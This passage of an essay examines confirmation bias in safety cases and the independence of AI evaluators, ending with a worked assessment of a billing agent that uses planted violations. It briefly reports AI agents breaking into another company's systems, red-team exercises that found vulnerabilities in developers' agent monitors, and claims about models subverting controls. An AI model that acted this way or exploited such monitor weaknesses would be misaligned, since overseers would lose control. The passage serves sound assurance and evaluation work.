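The independent adviser did not prevent the error, which is what we would expect if all three organisations shared the assumption. Considering the opposite might have helped. An engineer who has to imagine that a Nimrod has caught fire in flight, and explain where the fire started, will think about places where fuel runs close to something hot.

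Haddon-Cave's criticism was easier to make because he wrote after the fire, when he knew which pipe mattered. We also can't tell from a single disaster how many others safety cases have prevented. But assuming the aircraft was "safe anyway" would have been a poor reason for careless work even if it had never caught fire.

### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) compares her objections with Haddon-Cave's and lists confirmation bias first among them. She argues that people who write safety cases look for evidence for a conclusion they have already reached. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a related danger, a "paperwork culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time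 making it safe.

Leveson's criticism extends to the regulators who read safety cases. In *NYTimes* (2014), an email discussion among safety engineers on the System Safety Mailing List, Andrew Rae summarised her view that a safety case draws regulators into its authors' way of thinking when they ought to be challenging it. Peter Ladkin replied by asking why the same thing doesn't happen to designated engineering representatives, who approve aircraft designs on behalf of the American regulator and often work for the manufacturer. His question is fair, but it assumes that these engineers are not biased, and testing that would require measuring how many faults they miss.

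Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases against objections that they think rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they regard the risk of confirmation bias as credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further, saying researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of the bias.

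### Recording the objections

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby agree that confirmation bias is a natural concern, since the people who write a safety case are trying to argue for the system. They consider competent outside reviewers a good defence, but point out that these reviewers mostly arrive near the end. By then the writers have committed themselves, and under Tetlock's model they are likely to answer criticism with defensive bolstering.

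Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want authors to search for objections, which they call defeaters, throughout the work and record them in the case along with the answers. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for it. Suppose a developer claims that its model can't carry out a cyberattack because it failed all 50 test tasks. If another team has got the model to complete such an attack, that is a rebutting defeater. If the testers gave the model only one attempt at each task, that is an undercutting defeater, because the model might have succeeded on a second attempt.

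Authors can also write a countercase, a full argument that the system is unsafe. This is closer to considering the opposite than listing separate objections is, because they have to explain how the system could cause harm.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to advanced AI systems. The assessors must refute or sustain each defeater, and if they sustain one, the developer has to change the argument or the system. The case stays incomplete until the assessors have either dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a remaining doubt. Because AI developers work quickly and have limited staff, the paper also proposes a way to prioritize defeaters.

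It matters who writes the defeaters. Koriat and colleagues found that some people who had to argue against their own answer wrote reasons supporting it, and an engineer who believes in a system can similarly record a weak objection and then refute it. A long list of refuted objections may also reassure readers too much, since it shows only that the authors could answer the objections they thought of. Authors who are short of time can also put off the objections most likely to defeat the case. Having an outsider write some of the defeaters and help decide their order would make all three problems less likely.

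Bloomfield and Rushby hope to reduce bias without making assessors so cautious that they reject good systems. Whether this works depends on how assessors treat the remaining doubts. Critics can always think of one more objection, so an organisation that approves a system only when nobody has any doubts will reject safe systems as well as faulty ones.

The main experiments on considering the opposite and accountability did not involve red teams or people who write safety cases, so any benefit to them is inferred from studies of students, auditors, police officers and risk analysts. Safety engineering has a wider problem with untested methods. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found that people who propose ways to calculate confidence in a safety argument seldom test their methods in controlled experiments or against past cases. They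 usually present an example in which the method gives a plausible result, as they had every reason to expect.

### Reviews of AI developers' risk reports

AI developers have begun to publish risk reports, which serve much the same purpose as safety cases. In 2025, Anthropic released a pilot report on the danger that its Claude models might act against people's intentions. It concluded that the risk of the models contributing substantially to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

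Anthropic chose METR as a reviewer but did not pay it. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts no compensation for this work, although developers have given it access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic answered METR's written questions, let it interview key employees and showed it internal material, including the draft of the internal review (METR, 2025). Unless METR recorded its own judgment before reading that draft, agreement between the two reviews is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent reviews.

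METR does not always agree with the developer. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that part of Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) published two versions of this review, and the second covers changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. The criticism seems to have had an effect. But a developer can respond by rethinking its conclusion or by finding better arguments for it, and someone who reads only the improved text can't tell which happened.

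The timing is better for later reports. According to METR's *Updates*, METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report that autumn. After several such reviews, Anthropic's staff have good reason to expect one while they are still writing, which is when accountability is most likely to make people self-critical. But METR publishes its views, so staff can guess what it thinks and may prepare for its known concerns while overlooking others.

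In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, also found new ones. These results show that the developers' own staff had missed vulnerabilities, but not that outsiders are better at finding them, since nobody gave a team of insiders the same three weeks.

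A developer can also control what an outside evaluator publishes. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement before the model's release, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's summary. METR stated this at the top of the summary. An evaluator who knows the developer must approve the text has a reason to soften it, even if the developer never asks for a change.

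### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They don't have access to customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

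Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, directly and already runs a joint business group with it. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, but a consulting firm can want to keep a client happy without owning its shares. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer.

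On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had chosen Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* gives the terms in detail. Apollo has six people at the company for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's.

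The main complaint is that the evaluators have limited access to OpenAI's employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can ask for others. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluators' teams. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) OpenAI replies that this kind of evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

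These limits can bias a finding even if the evaluator is completely fair, because an evaluator who sees only the evidence a developer selected will share the developer's blind spots. Apollo has some protection against this. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can tell readers when OpenAI has refused.

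How a developer words the question also matters. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way "to confirm or provide additional evidence to claims" about safety, as well as to protect against blind spots. Apollo will assess four claims that each describe a safe outcome, such as the claim that training did not encourage the models to subvert their developers' controls. Apollo can still find a claim false, but it could easily miss a danger that none of the four covers, so METR's freedom to decide what to look for is a useful addition.

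Before publication, the developer is the reader most likely to question evaluators closely, and evaluators know which answer it would prefer. Evaluators who can dispute redactions in public also have a second audience to consider. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could use, but evaluators should record their finding before the repair, or readers may never learn how serious the original problem was.

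All these arrangements are voluntary. Illinois's SB 315 would require audits by law, so developers couldn't avoid them altogether. But the compulsory pollution audits in Gujarat showed that a legal requirement doesn't make auditors independent.

### One assessment from start to finish

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to resolve customers' billing problems overnight. The agent is allowed to open only the accounts involved in a complaint. The company plans a limited trial in which staff can reverse any change the next morning. Before the trial, it asks three evaluators to read 400 recorded test sessions. The following procedure applies both remedies and measures whether they work.

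Before reading anything, the evaluators write down what counts as a violation, including attempts that other software blocks. They will reject the agent if they confirm a single violation. They will approve it only if their search would have had more than a 95% chance of finding a violation if one session in 100 contained one. Simonson and Staw tested a similar step on failing projects, but its use in safety assessments is an inference. Criteria written in advance may omit a danger that the evaluators discover later, so they need to be able to add criteria, as long as they record which ones they added late.

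A colleague who will not read the sessions plants faults by making 20 extra sessions in which the agent opens a forbidden account, then mixing them with the other 400. The evaluators know that some sessions are fake, but not which ones or how many. This step is an inference, based partly on van Brussel's results on feedback. It takes the colleague a few days. Invented violations may also be easier to spot than real ones, which would make the evaluators look better than they are.

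Each evaluator reads the sessions without knowing what the others think, and they then combine their results.

| | Planted violations | Real test sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 380 |

They spend two hours investigating each of the 20 real sessions they flagged and find that all were harmless. These false alarms cost 40 hours. The evaluators have therefore found no real violation, but they also know that they miss some. If a share r of sessions contains a violation and the evaluators catch a share d of violations, the chance of finding none in n sessions is:

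(1 − rd)ⁿ

With r at 1% and n at 400, the answer depends heavily on d:

| Share of violations caught | Chance of finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.8% |
| 80% | 4.0% |
| 56% | 10.6% |

At 80%, the agent passes. But 16 out of 20 is a small sample, and the true share could plausibly be as low as 56% (the bottom of the 95% confidence interval). To be cautious, the evaluators read another 140 sessions, which brings the chance below 5% even at 56%. They find nothing. Without the planted faults, they would have assumed they had caught everything and stopped at 400.

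**A short case against the finding.** Each evaluator now gives one or two reasons why approving the agent might be a mistake. Two say that the agent may behave differently with real customers. The third notices that all the planted violations involved strangers' accounts, and suggests that the agent might open a relative's account through a shared address. The evaluators search the records for shared addresses and find no such case.

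Researchers have tested considering the opposite in other settings, with mixed results, and applying it to safety assessments is an inference from that work. Writing down reasons the verdict might be wrong takes half an hour, and checking them may take days. The exercise can also make evaluators doubt a correct finding, so they should change their verdict only if an objection holds up when checked.

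The evaluators know from the start that an outside engineer will question them, but not who it will be or what that person thinks. The company draws the engineer at random from a list of five only after the evaluators finish their report. Before giving any opinion of the agent, the engineer asks how they searched and what they might have missed. Tetlock and colleagues tested the effect of an unknown audience on people's political opinions, so its effect here is also inferred. The company has to find five people who know enough to spot a weak argument, get them to sign confidentiality agreements and accept a delay of perhaps a week. Finding reviewers would be hardest for an advanced AI model, because few people have the expertise and many of them have already said publicly what they think of the developer.

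**Managers should give credit for a sound search that finds nothing.** Brazel and colleagues found that auditors are penalised when their scepticism turns up no problem. To avoid this, the evaluators' manager should rate their search before learning the verdict, though this remedy is inferred from the auditing result. Evaluators may just produce more paperwork if the manager rewards long reports, so the rating should depend mostly on how many planted faults they caught.

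But evaluators can catch more planted faults by flagging more sessions. Under the bell-curve model of signal detection, a team that catches 80% of violations and flags 5% of harmless sessions could catch 90% with no extra skill if it flagged about 11% of harmless sessions. In the first 400 sessions, the team would catch two more of the 20 planted faults, but it would raise about 46 false alarms instead of 20 and spend 52 more hours on the work. The manager should therefore count false alarms as well. The extra flagging is probably not worth the time for a billing trial that staff can reverse the next morning, but it probably would be if the agent could change patients' drug doses.
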